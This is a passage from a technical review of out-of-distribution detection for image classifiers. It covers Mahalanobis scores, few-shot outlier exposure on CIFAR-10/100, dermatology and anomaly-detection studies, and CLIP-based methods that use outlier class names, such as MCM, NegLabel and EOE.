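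Two entries need caution. The paper lists the same CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 results for BiT before and after fine-tuning, which is probably a copying error. The values are close to Fort and colleagues' results for the fine-tuned network, so they probably belong to the fine-tuned BiT. The 99.87% for the fine-tuned ViT is also hard to reconcile with Fort and colleagues' result. They got 98.42% from the same architecture, even though their model classified CIFAR-10 more accurately.

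Relative Mahalanobis was also less sensitive to how long the classifier was trained. In a test on bacterial DNA, the plain score's AUROC fell from 66.19% to 53.10% as the classifier trained for longer and became more accurate, while the relative score's AUROC rose and then levelled off. For small image networks, though, the relative method mainly makes up for the weakness of the plain score. On the near outliers for CIFAR-100 in OpenOOD v1.5, it performed only about as well as MSP.

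### The human baseline

Fort and colleagues also estimated how well a person can tell the two CIFAR datasets apart. Their program showed 20 test images at a time, drawn with equal probability from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the user clicked on every image they thought belonged to one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The results appear to come from a single author, who reviewed 3,780 images in three sessions in April 2021. The AUROC ranged from 95.67% to 96.14% across the sessions and averaged 95.90%.

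The user's AUROC of 95.90% is not really comparable with the best ViT's, although the two look tied and Fort later wrote that large pretrained models had closed the gap to human performance. The user either clicked on an image or did not, and gave no degrees of confidence. For yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is the average of the share of CIFAR-10 images clicked and the share of CIFAR-100 images left alone. If the user clicked on 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, an AUROC of 95.90% means that they wrongly clicked on only 3.2% of the CIFAR-100 images, far less than the 18.73% that R50+ViT-B/16 wrongly flagged when it caught the same share of CIFAR-10 images.

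The person also had an easier task, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge. The person had to remember only the ten outlier classes, which the CIFAR-100 classifier had never seen. In this respect, the task was closer to CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, where the ViT reached 98.52% but still wrongly flagged 6.89% of the ID images when it caught 95% of the outliers. However, the person worked only from the class names, without any training images. Fort and colleagues do not claim that 96% is the best a person can do, and a test of one author could not establish that.

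### The remaining errors

Fort and colleagues looked at the CIFAR-10 images that the fine-tuned ViT placed closest to the CIFAR-100 classes. The top two were a fox labelled "cat" and a kangaroo labelled "deer". CIFAR-100 has classes for foxes and kangaroos, so it was correct to treat these images as in-distribution, but the benchmark counted them as errors. A tractor labelled "truck" was a similar case.

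Most of the other examples were vehicles. CIFAR-10's "automobile" class and CIFAR-100's "bus" class both contain many vans, and the "truck" and "pickup truck" classes also overlap. The images are small and blurry enough that a person could easily disagree with the labels. Fort and colleagues argue that the overlap limits how well any model can do.

They do not count errors of this kind, but the best achievable score must be fairly high, because the same network exceeded 99% after training on a few labelled CIFAR-10 images, as the next section describes. Wrong labels and ambiguous vehicles can therefore explain only a small part of the 3.8-point gap between 96.23% and a perfect score.

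### Results since 2021

The highest AUROC we found for CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 without training on outliers is 97.98%, which Fort reported in 2022 for a larger network, ViT-L/16, with the Mahalanobis score. On the same network, Relative Mahalanobis reached 97.11% and MSP reached 94.28%. The 97.98% figure is listed in the paper's results table under a single ViT-L/16, but one passage describes it as the result of an ensemble of several ViTs.

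Later work has focused on extracting more information from the embeddings. *X-Mahalanobis* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines embeddings from several layers of a pretrained transformer, giving each layer a calculated weight, instead of using only the last layer before the output. *ScientistTwo* (2026), a paper about an autonomous AI research system, lists the published result of X-Mahalanobis on this pair as 96.47% and the result of the system's own rerun as 95.91%.

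The system then built on X-Mahalanobis with a method called Procrustes-DS. The paper reports an AUROC of 97.51% and an FPR95 of 12.61% for this method, compared with an FPR95 of 22.30% for the rerun of X-Mahalanobis. Relative Mahalanobis accounts for most of the improvement. A version that used only a weighted form of it reached an AUROC of 97.18% on CIFAR-10, although its average over six outlier sets, most of them far-OOD, was slightly lower than that of X-Mahalanobis. This pattern would be expected of a score that ignores features the ID classes share. The CIFAR-10 result also shows that relative Mahalanobis can help a fine-tuned ViT, contrary to what Ren and colleagues found with theirs.

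De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, train a small network on ID images to predict each layer's embedding from the previous layer's, and treat large prediction errors as a sign of an outlier. Adding this signal to Mahalanobis++ lowered the average FPR95 for all 38 of their pretrained networks on both CIFAR sets, though the gains were largest for outliers that differed clearly from the ID images.

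Pretraining on a large dataset does not guarantee a result near 96%. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP to compare images with text labels. Its method reaches 84.19% on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 and 91.81% in the reverse direction. The first result is about the level of the best detectors before Fort and colleagues' experiment.

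## A few outlier images added to a pretrained model

Fort and colleagues reached 96.23% AUROC on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 without using any outliers in training. They then added a few labelled CIFAR-10 images and trained a new final layer on top of the network, a method they call few-shot outlier exposure. One image from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes raised the AUROC to 98.70%, and ten from each raised it to 99.46%.

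The test outliers, however, came from the same ten classes as the training outliers. In other experiments, training on a handful of outliers gave less impressive results for classes that were not in the training data.

### The method

Fort and colleagues start with R50+ViT-B/16, either as pretrained or after fine-tuning on the ID classes. They freeze its weights and compute an embedding for each ID training image and each of the few outliers. They then train a linear classifier on these embeddings, with one output for each of the K ID classes and one for each of the O outlier classes. For CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, the classifier has 100 + 10 = 110 outputs.

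The confidence score is the total probability on the known classes:

$$\mathrm{score}(x)=p(\mathrm{in}\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(k\mid x)$$

Suppose the classifier gives an image of a CIFAR-10 automobile a probability of 0.30 for "pickup truck", 0.10 for "bus", 0.05 for the other known classes together, 0.45 for "automobile" and 0.10 for the other outlier classes. The score is the total probability of the known classes, 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.45. An ordinary pickup truck should score close to 1.

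Ten outliers would have almost no influence among 50,000 ID images, so Fort and colleagues repeat each outlier Γ times during training:

$$\Gamma=\frac{N_{\mathrm{in}}}{N_{\mathrm{out}}}\cdot\frac{O}{K}$$

Here $N_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $N_{\mathrm{out}}$ are the numbers of ID images and outliers. With one image from each of ten outlier classes, Γ is (50,000/10) × (10/100) = 500. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so each outlier class counts as much as each known class. With ten images per class, Γ falls to 50. Copies of an image have the same embedding, so they increase its influence on training without adding information. A penalty on large weights limits how closely the classifier can fit a single image.

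For CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, each outlier image appears 5,000 times in the training data, so outliers make up ten elevenths of it. This lowers every image's score but should do little harm to the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

### Results with one to 100 images per class

The table gives AUROC in percent. The first row is the Mahalanobis result without outliers, for comparison.

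| Outlier images per class | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, not fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, not fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 96.23 | – | 98.52 |
| 1 | 88.73 | 98.70 | 94.35 | 98.96 |
| 2 | 92.94 | 99.02 | 95.10 | 99.11 |
| 3 | 93.25 | 99.16 | 95.60 | 99.17 |
| 10 | 95.73 | 99.46 | 96.42 | 99.29 |
| 100 | 97.70 | 99.67 | 97.38 | 99.50 |

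On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, adding ten outlier images in total cut the share of misordered pairs from 3.8% to 1.3%, and adding a hundred cut it to 0.5%. The gain on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 is smaller, partly because the network already ordered 98.52% of pairs correctly without outlier images.

Fine-tuning made more difference than the number of outliers. In both directions, the fine-tuned network with one outlier image per class did better than the network without fine-tuning did with 100. Both versions used all the labelled ID images to train the final layer, so the advantage comes from training the rest of the network on them too.

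Fort and colleagues explain this by how the embeddings cluster. A simple model shows why clustering can matter so much. Suppose embeddings have D coordinates, and a known class and an outlier class have the same standard deviation along each of them. The distance between their means is r standard deviations. The classifier knows the mean of the known class, estimates the other from n outlier images, and scores each new image by its position along the line between the two. The AUROC is then roughly

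$$\Phi\left(\frac{r^2}{\sqrt{2\,(r^2+D/n)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term D/n reflects the accidental features of the chosen outliers, such as their background or colour, which pull the line in the wrong direction.

With 768 coordinates and r = 4, one outlier image gives an AUROC of about 66%, and reaching 99% takes 100 images. With r = 10, a single image is enough for 99%. Making the clusters two and a half times tighter therefore improves AUROC about as much as using a hundred times more outliers. Real embeddings are messier, but the spread of the results fits this explanation. With one image per class on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, the reported variation was 1.08 points without fine-tuning and 0.08 points with it, so the choice of image mattered much less after fine-tuning.

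### When outlier labels help

Someone who collects outliers may not know their classes, so Fort and colleagues also tried putting all the outliers into one extra class. For images, this reduced detection performance slightly after fine-tuning and more without it.

Geometry probably explains part of the difference. If a linear classifier has a single extra class for outliers, the region it assigns to that class is always convex, so every point between two embeddings in the region is also in it. A region that contains both frogs and trucks may therefore also contain some known classes that lie between them. Separate outputs for frogs and trucks avoid this. After fine-tuning, the known classes are compact and easier to exclude from the outlier region.

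The paper gives exact figures for a similar experiment on bacterial DNA. The classifier was trained to recognize ten classes of bacteria and had to reject 60 others. Its network was pretrained without labels, and the final classifier had a hidden layer. In each pair of figures, the first is the AUROC with a single outlier class and the second is the AUROC with separate outlier classes.

| Outlier examples per class | Not fine-tuned, one class / separate | Fine-tuned, one class / separate |
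|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.32 / 74.95 | 84.36 / 82.21 |
| 10 | 77.81 / 79.00 | 87.02 / 86.49 |
| 100 | 80.21 / 82.17 | 87.94 / 88.49 |

Class labels for the outliers helped most when there were many examples and the network was not fine-tuned. With one example per class and a fine-tuned network, they lowered performance by about two points. In that case, the classifier has one example of each of 60 classes, instead of the 60 examples of a single class it would have if the classes were merged.

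### Training and test outliers from the same classes

Few-shot outlier exposure makes detection similar to ordinary classification. The CIFAR classifier learns 110 classes, ten of them from very few images, and the test measures whether it can distinguish those ten from the other hundred. OpenOOD v1.5 forbids this kind of overlap between the outlier classes used in training and testing. The set-up also resembles how Winkens and colleagues computed CLP, where they trained classifiers on both datasets to measure how easily the two datasets can be confused.

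The results still show that a fine-tuned ViT's embeddings contain the features that separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, and that ten images are enough to find them. But they don't show that exposure to automobiles and frogs would help the network reject something else, such as a helicopter.

One could test this by training on images from five CIFAR-10 classes and testing on the other five, but Fort and colleagues report no such experiment. The results might be disappointing, since Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2018 that training on CIFAR-10 outliers hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier detect other outlier sets. But their network was small and not pretrained.

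The summed score could make detection of new classes worse. Suppose the classifier is shown an unfamiliar vehicle and gives probabilities of 0.49 for bus, 0.49 for pickup truck, and 0.02 for all the outlier classes combined. The MSP of 0.49 is low enough to suggest an outlier, but the summed score is 0.98. The summed score detects an outlier only if the image looks more like the known outliers than like the known classes.

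Fort and colleagues give two practical reasons for this setting. Some applications need very reliable detection, and the teams that build them are willing to collect a few known outliers. Other teams retrain their models continuously and, after catching an outlier, want the next version to recognise similar ones.

Both uses are reasonable, and the benefit depends on how often the same kinds of outlier return. The AUROC on a mixture of outliers is the weighted average of the AUROCs on its parts. If half of future outliers come from classes already caught, with an AUROC of 99.46%, and the other half stay at the earlier 96.23%, the overall AUROC is 97.8%. This is still a useful gain, provided that exposure doesn't harm detection of the other half.

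The DNA benchmark would have allowed a stricter test than the one Fort and colleagues ran, in which they drew their training outliers from the test outlier classes. Its ten known classes are bacteria discovered before 2011, its 60 validation outlier classes were discovered in the years between, and its 60 test outlier classes were discovered after 2016. Training on the validation outliers and testing on the later ones would have closely matched what a laboratory faces.

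### Unseen skin conditions

Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, did use different outlier classes for training, validation and testing. Their data consisted of 14,427 cases from clinics in California and Hawaii, each with up to six photographs taken on ordinary digital cameras. The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases were the known classes. The other 199 were outliers, with 68 used for training, 66 for validation and 65 for the test.

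This is a demanding near-OOD test because the outliers are also skin conditions and come from the same clinics. The training set had only 1,111 outlier cases, about 16 per condition, and some conditions had just one or two.

The main network was a BiT ResNet pretrained on JFT, a very large photograph collection. Roy and colleagues compared ordinary outlier exposure with a single outlier class and with a separate class for each training outlier condition. They then added a second term to the loss. For a training outlier with condition c, the whole loss is

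$$-\log p(c\mid x)-\lambda\log p(\mathrm{out}\mid x)$$

where p(out | x) is the total probability on all the outlier conditions. This total is also the detection score.

Suppose the classifier gives the correct outlier condition a probability of 0.2. It might put 0.6 on other outlier conditions and 0.2 on known ones, or 0.1 and 0.7. The first term is 1.61 in both cases, although the second mistake is much worse for detection. With λ = 0.1, the second term adds 0.02 when known conditions get 0.2 and 0.12 when they get 0.7. The second term is therefore smaller when the network recognises an image as an outlier, even if the network picks the wrong outlier condition, which is the best it can do with a condition it has never seen.

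| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy on known conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 72.1 | 81.3 | 69.1 |
| Mahalanobis, no outliers | 68.1 | 90.4 | 69.1 |
| Outlier exposure with MSP | 72.9 | 81.0 | 68.2 |
| One outlier class | 75.6 | 72.3 | 72.8 |
| Separate outlier classes | 78.3 | 72.9 | 75.6 |
| Separate classes and second term, λ = 0.1 | 79.4 | 65.9 | 74.0 |
| Separate classes and second term, λ = 0.5 | 75.1 | 76.3 | 62.6 |
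| Separate classes and second term, λ = 1 | 71.3 | 80.7 | 50.5 |

Training on some rare conditions helped the network detect others. The best version gained 7.3 points over MSP, while ordinary outlier exposure gained only 0.8. Most of the larger gain came from giving outliers their own classes. The second term added about one point of AUROC, roughly the spread between runs, and a larger λ made detection much worse.

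Some of that gain may come simply from training on more dermatology images. Accuracy on the known conditions also rose, from 69.1% to 75.6% with separate outlier classes, so the rare cases seem to have helped the network learn more about skin in general, which could improve outlier detection too.

The AUROC rose with the number of outlier conditions, from 73.1% with 17 conditions to 77.4% with 34, 78.7% with 51 and 79.4% with all 68. Roy and colleagues see no plateau, though each gain was smaller than the last. The number of cases also rose, from 230 to 1,111, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more conditions from the effect of more cases.

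The choice of pretraining mattered less than it did for the CIFAR pairs. With the best loss, a network pretrained on ImageNet reached 77.0%, and two networks that had also trained on unlabelled skin photographs reached 77.2% and 78.8%. All three were ResNets, which gained the least from pretraining in Fort and colleagues' comparison. An ensemble of five networks with two kinds of pretraining reached 83.0%, the best result in the paper.

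Roy and colleagues point out that a deployed system may meet outlier conditions it has already seen, so their test may underestimate its performance. None of their test outliers came from a known outlier class, whereas all of those in the CIFAR study did. Exposure to ten images per class removed 86% of the misordered CIFAR pairs that remained after fine-tuning, while exposure to about 16 cases per skin condition removed 26% in the dermatology study. The datasets and networks differ too much to attribute the whole difference to class overlap, but the dermatology result is the better guide to performance on new outlier classes.

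### A few images of unrelated things

Random photographs are much easier to collect than outliers from the right domain. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) measured how many random photographs a detector needs. In most of their experiments, one class counts as normal and the other classes of the same dataset are the anomalies. The training outliers come from a different collection and exclude the test images. For ImageNet-30, a set of 30 ImageNet classes, they come from ImageNet-22K with ImageNet-1K removed.

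They compared two detectors, both without pretraining at first. One is a standard binary classifier that separates normal images from outliers. The other, the hypersphere classifier, pulls normal embeddings towards a central point and pushes outliers away from it. In its simplest form, the loss is the squared distance $d^2$ from the centre for a normal image and

$$-\log\left(1-e^{-d^2}\right)$$

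for an outlier. An outlier with a squared distance of 0.1 adds 2.35 to the loss, and one with a squared distance of 3 adds only 0.05. The hypersphere classifier treats anything far from the centre as anomalous, in any direction. A binary classifier draws a flat boundary through the embeddings, so an unfamiliar image far from all the training data may end up on the normal side.

With all the available outliers, the binary classifier reached 97.7% on ImageNet-30, compared with 91.6% for the best earlier method. About 256 random outliers were enough to beat that method. In an earlier workshop version of this work, *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) needed only 64, but the best earlier method in their comparison reached only 85.7%. The hypersphere classifier was better than the binary one with very few outliers, but the binary one overtook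 it at about eight on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on ImageNet-30.

Liznerski and colleagues also trained detectors with a single outlier. The best choice for each class gave the hypersphere classifier an average AUROC of 77.7% on CIFAR-10 and 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes. However, they found these images by searching for the best test-set results, which nobody could do in practice. The same kind of search for harmful outliers found images that reduced the binary classifier's average on ImageNet to 26.3%, far worse than guessing. Performance with a single outlier therefore depends heavily on which image is used, and a random one will usually give a result between these extremes.

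It is less clear why so few images help. Ruff and colleagues suggest that every photograph contains informative features at many scales, from fine texture to overall layout. Detection fell sharply when they blurred the 64 training outliers, which they take as support for this explanation.

But blurring only the outliers also lets the classifier separate them from normal images by sharpness alone, a shortcut that fails when the test anomalies are sharp. Liznerski and colleagues later removed fine detail from every image, including the normal and test images. In a random search for the best single outlier, this changed the AUROC by between +0.5 and −4.5 points. That experiment used one outlier rather than 64, but it suggests that the shortcut caused much of the earlier drop.

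### Where random photographs fail

Detecting anomalies is easier with one normal class than with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, because the normal images are all of one kind. Liznerski and colleagues also tested the reverse, treating all classes but one as normal and the remaining class as anomalous. This setup is much closer to near-OOD detection, and it required more outliers to reach good results.

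Random photographs were of little use as outliers for detecting subtle anomalies. In MVTec-AD, a dataset of manufactured objects such as screws and bottles, the anomalies are defects. With ImageNet-22K as the outlier set, the hypersphere classifier reached about 70% and the binary classifier 66%, while the best specialised methods reach about 99%. Adding more outliers made hardly any difference. A network can distinguish a screw from a cat without using any detail of the screw's thread, so this training does not push it to learn what a damaged thread looks like.

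The same weakness probably limited outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 in 2018. The dermatology outliers didn't have it because the network could only separate them from the known conditions by the appearance of the skin.

Unrelated outliers added little to a pretrained model's performance on ordinary photographs. Liznerski and colleagues used CLIP to compare each image with two captions, one naming the normal class and one reading "a photo of something". Without any training images, this method scored 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 99.88% on ImageNet-30. Fine-tuning CLIP on normal images and outliers raised the scores to 99.6% and 99.90%. The gain was larger on textures, from 90.2% to 94.6%, although some of it may come from the normal images.

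### Recent tests on unseen outliers

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the few-shot CIFAR experiment with separate training and test classes. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, ran a related test with more outliers. He fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 to sort apple leaf photographs into five classes (four diseases and healthy leaves). The training outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a set of images that ImageNet classifiers tend to get wrong. The test outliers came from three other datasets.

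| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Independent outputs, no outliers | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Extra outlier class | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Energy fine-tuning trains the network to give outliers a higher energy than ID images. With independent outputs, the network computes each class's probability separately, so all five probabilities can be low at once. The version with an extra outlier class also uses independent outputs, which may explain some of its advantage over ordinary outlier exposure.

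Shah excludes the extra outlier class from his ranking and treats it as an approximate upper bound because it uses labelled outliers. But outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning use the same 1,600 images and also require them to be identified as outliers, so the extra class's near-perfect result should be included in the ranking. The result shows that an explicit outlier class can generalize to datasets absent from training.

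However, the outliers were easy to detect. Shah counts flowers as near-OOD, but a network can reject them by learning what a close-up of an apple leaf looks like. A leaf with a fifth disease would be a harder test. The original dataset contains rarer classes that could have provided this test, but he removed them.

Outlier exposure can also reduce accuracy on known classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one of them with TIN-597 as auxiliary outliers. Exposure improved detection on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It reduced accuracy by more than ten points on images of known classes with a changed appearance. The paper tested a large outlier set and no pretrained backbone, so the effect of adding ten images to a frozen ViT may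 be quite different.

Research on industrial defects comes closer to the missing experiment. In open-set supervised anomaly detection, a detector trains on a few labelled anomalies and must also recognise types it has never seen. *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies this setting to 3D scans of industrial objects. Its method, Open3D-AD, stores examples of normal objects in one memory and real and synthetic defects in another. It scores a new scan by combining the scan's distances to both. Such a score could address the problem with the summed probability, because an object unlike any known defect can still stand out by its distance from the normal examples.

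## Outlier class names given to image-text models

Few-shot outlier exposure needs at least one picture of each outlier class, but a developer may have only the class names. Fort and colleagues tested whether names alone were enough for CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions. On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, giving CLIP the ten CIFAR-10 class names raised its AUROC from 69.49% to 94.68%.

The outlier names were those of the ten outlier classes in the test. Later methods try to find outlier names, or a substitute for them, without knowing what the outliers will be. These methods work well on many far outliers, but on near outliers they perform much worse than using the true names.

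### How CLIP classifies from names

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Training gives an image and its own text similar embeddings. To build a classifier, one writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a bus", and compares its embedding with that of the image. If $s_k$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the text for class k, the class probabilities are

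$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{100\,s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{100\,s_j}}$$

CLIP learned the factor of 100 during its own training. Without it, the probabilities would be almost equal, because cosine similarities only range from −1 to 1.

This is called zero-shot classification, because it requires no training images of the classes. Adding a class only takes another line of text, but accuracy is lower on some datasets. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) reports 66.50% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a medium-sized CLIP model, compared with 83.30% for a small ResNet-18 fine-tuned on the training images.

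For ImageNet, researchers usually use class names that OpenAI reworded for CLIP, such as "vaulted or arched ceiling" for "vault". Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that choosing these names over the originals noticeably affects the results.

### Adding the names of the outliers

Fort and colleagues apply one softmax over both the known and the outlier class names. The confidence score is the total probability of the known names, as in their few-shot method.

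In an invented example, a classifier has only the class names "bus" and "pickup truck" and receives a picture of an automobile. The scaled similarities are 25 for "bus" and 26 for "pickup truck". The softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, so the classifier labels the automobile a pickup truck with fairly high confidence. If the name "automobile" is added, with a scaled similarity of 28, the exponentials relative to the largest are 0.05, 0.14 and 1, and the combined probability of the two original names falls to 0.16.

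CLIP produces the same image embedding whether or not "automobile" is on the list of class names. The embedding is closer to "automobile" than to "pickup truck", but this affects the softmax only when "automobile" is on the list.

The table gives the AUROCs, in percent, for a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder.

| Pair | Known names only | Outlier texts added | With outlier texts |
|---|---|---|---|
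| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 69.49 | CIFAR-10 class names | 94.68 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 89.17 | CIFAR-100 class names | 94.68 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 93.05 | "number" | 99.67 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 96.90 | "number" | 99.95 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 69.49 | "the opposite of" and each known name | 61.37 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 89.17 | "the opposite of" and each known name | 71.89 |

When the model is given only the known names, their probabilities always sum to 1, so those results must come from a different score, presumably the highest probability.

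The two 94.68% figures are the same result. Both directions use the same test images and the same 110 names, so swapping the roles of the datasets only turns a score of p into 1 − p, which leaves the AUROC unchanged. The gain is 25 points in one direction and 5.5 in the other only because the baseline AUROCs differ.

Putting "the opposite of" before class names, to avoid needing outlier names, did worse than using no outlier texts at all. This is probably because "the opposite of bus" still contains the word "bus", so its embedding stays close to that of "bus". The probability then splits between the two texts in a way that has little to do with whether the image is an outlier.

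Given the outlier class names, CLIP scored 94.68%, which is between the few-shot results for three and for ten images per outlier class on a Vision Transformer that had not been fine-tuned. The comparison is rough because the networks and their pretraining data differ, and the few-shot method also used all the labelled CIFAR-100 images. Fine-tuning the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100 gave 96.23% without any information about the outliers, so anyone who has the training images can do better than CLIP, even if CLIP has the correct outlier names.

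As with few-shot outlier exposure, the main limitation is that the outlier names come from the same classes as the test outliers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues write that knowing every outlier class in advance could count as an unfair advantage.

A partial list may still be realistic in some settings. A dermatology clinic could copy the names of rare conditions from a textbook even if it had no photographs of them, but this would only help if CLIP had learned what those conditions look like.

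### Maximum concept matching

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to use only the known names and improve the score. Yifei Ming and colleagues proposed maximum concept matching (MCM) in 2022. It takes the top softmax probability but leaves out the factor of 100. The similarities then differ so little that the score is approximately

$$\mathrm{MCM}(x)=\max_k\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j}}\approx\frac{1}{K}\left(1+s_{\max}-\bar s\right)$$

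where $s_{\max}$ is the similarity to the best-matching name and $\bar s$ is the average over all K names. MCM therefore measures how far the best name stands above the average one. With the factor of 100, the score depends mainly on the lead over the closest competitors.

Another invented example shows when this helps. Suppose there are 100 known names. A picture of a pickup truck has a similarity of 0.28 to "pickup truck", 0.275 to "bus" and 0.17 to every other name. An abstract pattern has a similarity of 0.24 to one name and 0.17 to the other 99. With the factor of 100, the truck's top probability is only 0.62, because "bus" gets most of the remaining probability, while the pattern's is 0.92. The detector would therefore rank the pattern as more familiar than the truck. With MCM, the truck scores 0.0111 and the pattern 0.0107, so the truck correctly ranks as more familiar.

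MCM does not help in the same way with near outliers. An image of an automobile, like one of a pickup truck, matches the name "pickup truck" much better than it matches the average CIFAR-100 name, since most of those names are animals, plants and household objects. Unless its match is clearly weaker than a real pickup truck's, the automobile will score like an image from a CIFAR-100 class.

### Negative labels from a word list

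NegLabel, published in 2024, chooses outlier names without knowing the actual outlier classes. It searches WordNet for the words least similar in meaning to the known class names and uses them as negative labels. If an image matches the negative labels well, the known names receive less probability, as in the automobile example.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran MCM, NegLabel and GL-MCM on the same data splits. GL-MCM extends MCM by also comparing the class names with local parts of the image. The table gives AUROC in percent for near and far outliers, using CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. The near outliers are CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-100, SSB-hard and NINCO for both ImageNet sets, and held-out classes from the same dataset for the satellite photographs and the textures.

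| ID set | MCM, near / far | GL-MCM, near / far | NegLabel, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 73.63 / 79.10 | 75.22 / 83.35 | 70.10 / 66.77 |
| ImageNet-200 | 84.60 / 96.90 | 85.77 / 97.13 | 86.08 / 97.96 |
| ImageNet-1K | 68.90 / 91.33 | 71.03 / 92.01 | 73.15 / 94.65 |
| Satellite photographs | 71.85 / 86.81 | 73.98 / 91.30 | 65.85 / 98.49 |
| Textures | 61.84 / 86.91 | 61.87 / 86.97 | 55.03 / 90.67 |

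On ImageNet-1K, NegLabel improved on MCM by 4.3 points for near outliers and 3.3 for far ones. But it reduced the number of misordered pairs by only 14% for near outliers, compared with 38% for far ones, and more than a quarter of the near pairs were still in the wrong order.

The difference is clearer on the satellite photographs, where NegLabel cut the share of misordered far pairs from 13% to 1.5% but was six points worse than MCM at near detection. The outliers there include "dense residential", when "sparse residential" is a known class, and the texture outliers include "dotted", when "polka-dotted" is known. NegLabel selects words far from the known names, so it is unlikely to choose the words that would identify these outliers.

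NegLabel's weak result on CIFAR-100 is harder to explain, since it did worse than MCM on far outliers too. A larger CLIP model did not help, reaching 72.14% on near outliers and 67.32% on far ones. CIFAR images are blurry when enlarged, and they may match unrelated words almost as well as the right ones. Word choice probably matters too. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* reports 84.19% for CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, but even that is ten points below the result from using the outlier classes' true names with an older and smaller CLIP model.

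MCM also does worse when there are more known classes. The two ImageNet rows use the same outliers, but when the number of known classes rises from 200 to 1,000, MCM loses 15.7 points on near outliers and 5.6 on far ones. With more class names, an outlier is more likely to resemble one of them.

### Outlier names from a language model

Another option is to guess names close to the known classes. An early method, ZOC, uses a text generator trained on captioned photographs to suggest words for each test picture from its CLIP embedding. Suggested words that aren't among the known class names serve as outlier names. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured 78.56% for ZOC on CIFAR-100's near outliers with the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder, about ten points above MCM.

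However, the suggested words may not have caused the improvement. Without outlier names, TAG reached 78.54% on the same test by averaging the maximum logit over several altered versions of each prompt. On ImageNet-1K, ZOC scored slightly lower than MCM, at 66.86% against 68.06%.

Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a language model to generate the names instead. Their method, EOE, gives GPT-3.5 the known class names and prompts it for other things that look similar. For near outliers, they prompt it for three categories that visually resemble each known class, such as a horse. For closely related classes such as bird species, they prompt it for other species not on the list.

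A guessed outlier name can help detection even when it is wrong. In one experiment, the language model suggested "submarine", and pictures of steam locomotives, which were outliers in the test, matched "submarine" better than any known class name. When Cao and colleagues instead asked the model for visually dissimilar or arbitrary categories, detection got worse.

EOE leaves out the factor of 100, as MCM does, and this makes the new names less effective in the softmax. In the invented automobile example, the unscaled similarities are 0.25, 0.26 and 0.28. They become probabilities of 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34, so the two known names keep two-thirds of the total even though "automobile" matches best. Cao and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for the best-matching outlier name:

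$$\mathrm{score}(x)=\max_{k\in\mathrm{known}}p(k\mid x)-\beta\max_{k\in\mathrm{guessed}}p(k\mid x)$$

They set β to 0.25. On their main near-OOD test, adding the names without the penalty (β = 0) gave an average AUROC of 98.28%, almost the same as MCM's 98.29%. The average rose to 98.59% with β = 0.25 and fell to 95.12% with β = 1. They recommend values between 0.25 and 0.5 based on results for the same test pairs, so the reported gains may be slightly optimistic.

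The table gives AUROC in percent with a ViT-B/16 encoder. ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 are small sets of ImageNet classes, chosen so that each class in one has similar classes in the other, such as horses and zebras. For birds, cars, foods and pets, half of the classes in a specialised dataset are known and the rest are outliers. The last column gives results using the true names of the outlier classes, where Cao and colleagues report them.

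| Test | Kind of outlier | MCM | EOE | True names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 vs ImageNet-20 | Near | 98.71 | 99.09 | 99.80 |
| ImageNet-20 vs ImageNet-10 | Near | 97.87 | 98.10 | 99.93 |
| Birds | Near | 67.51 | 73.41 | 81.42 |
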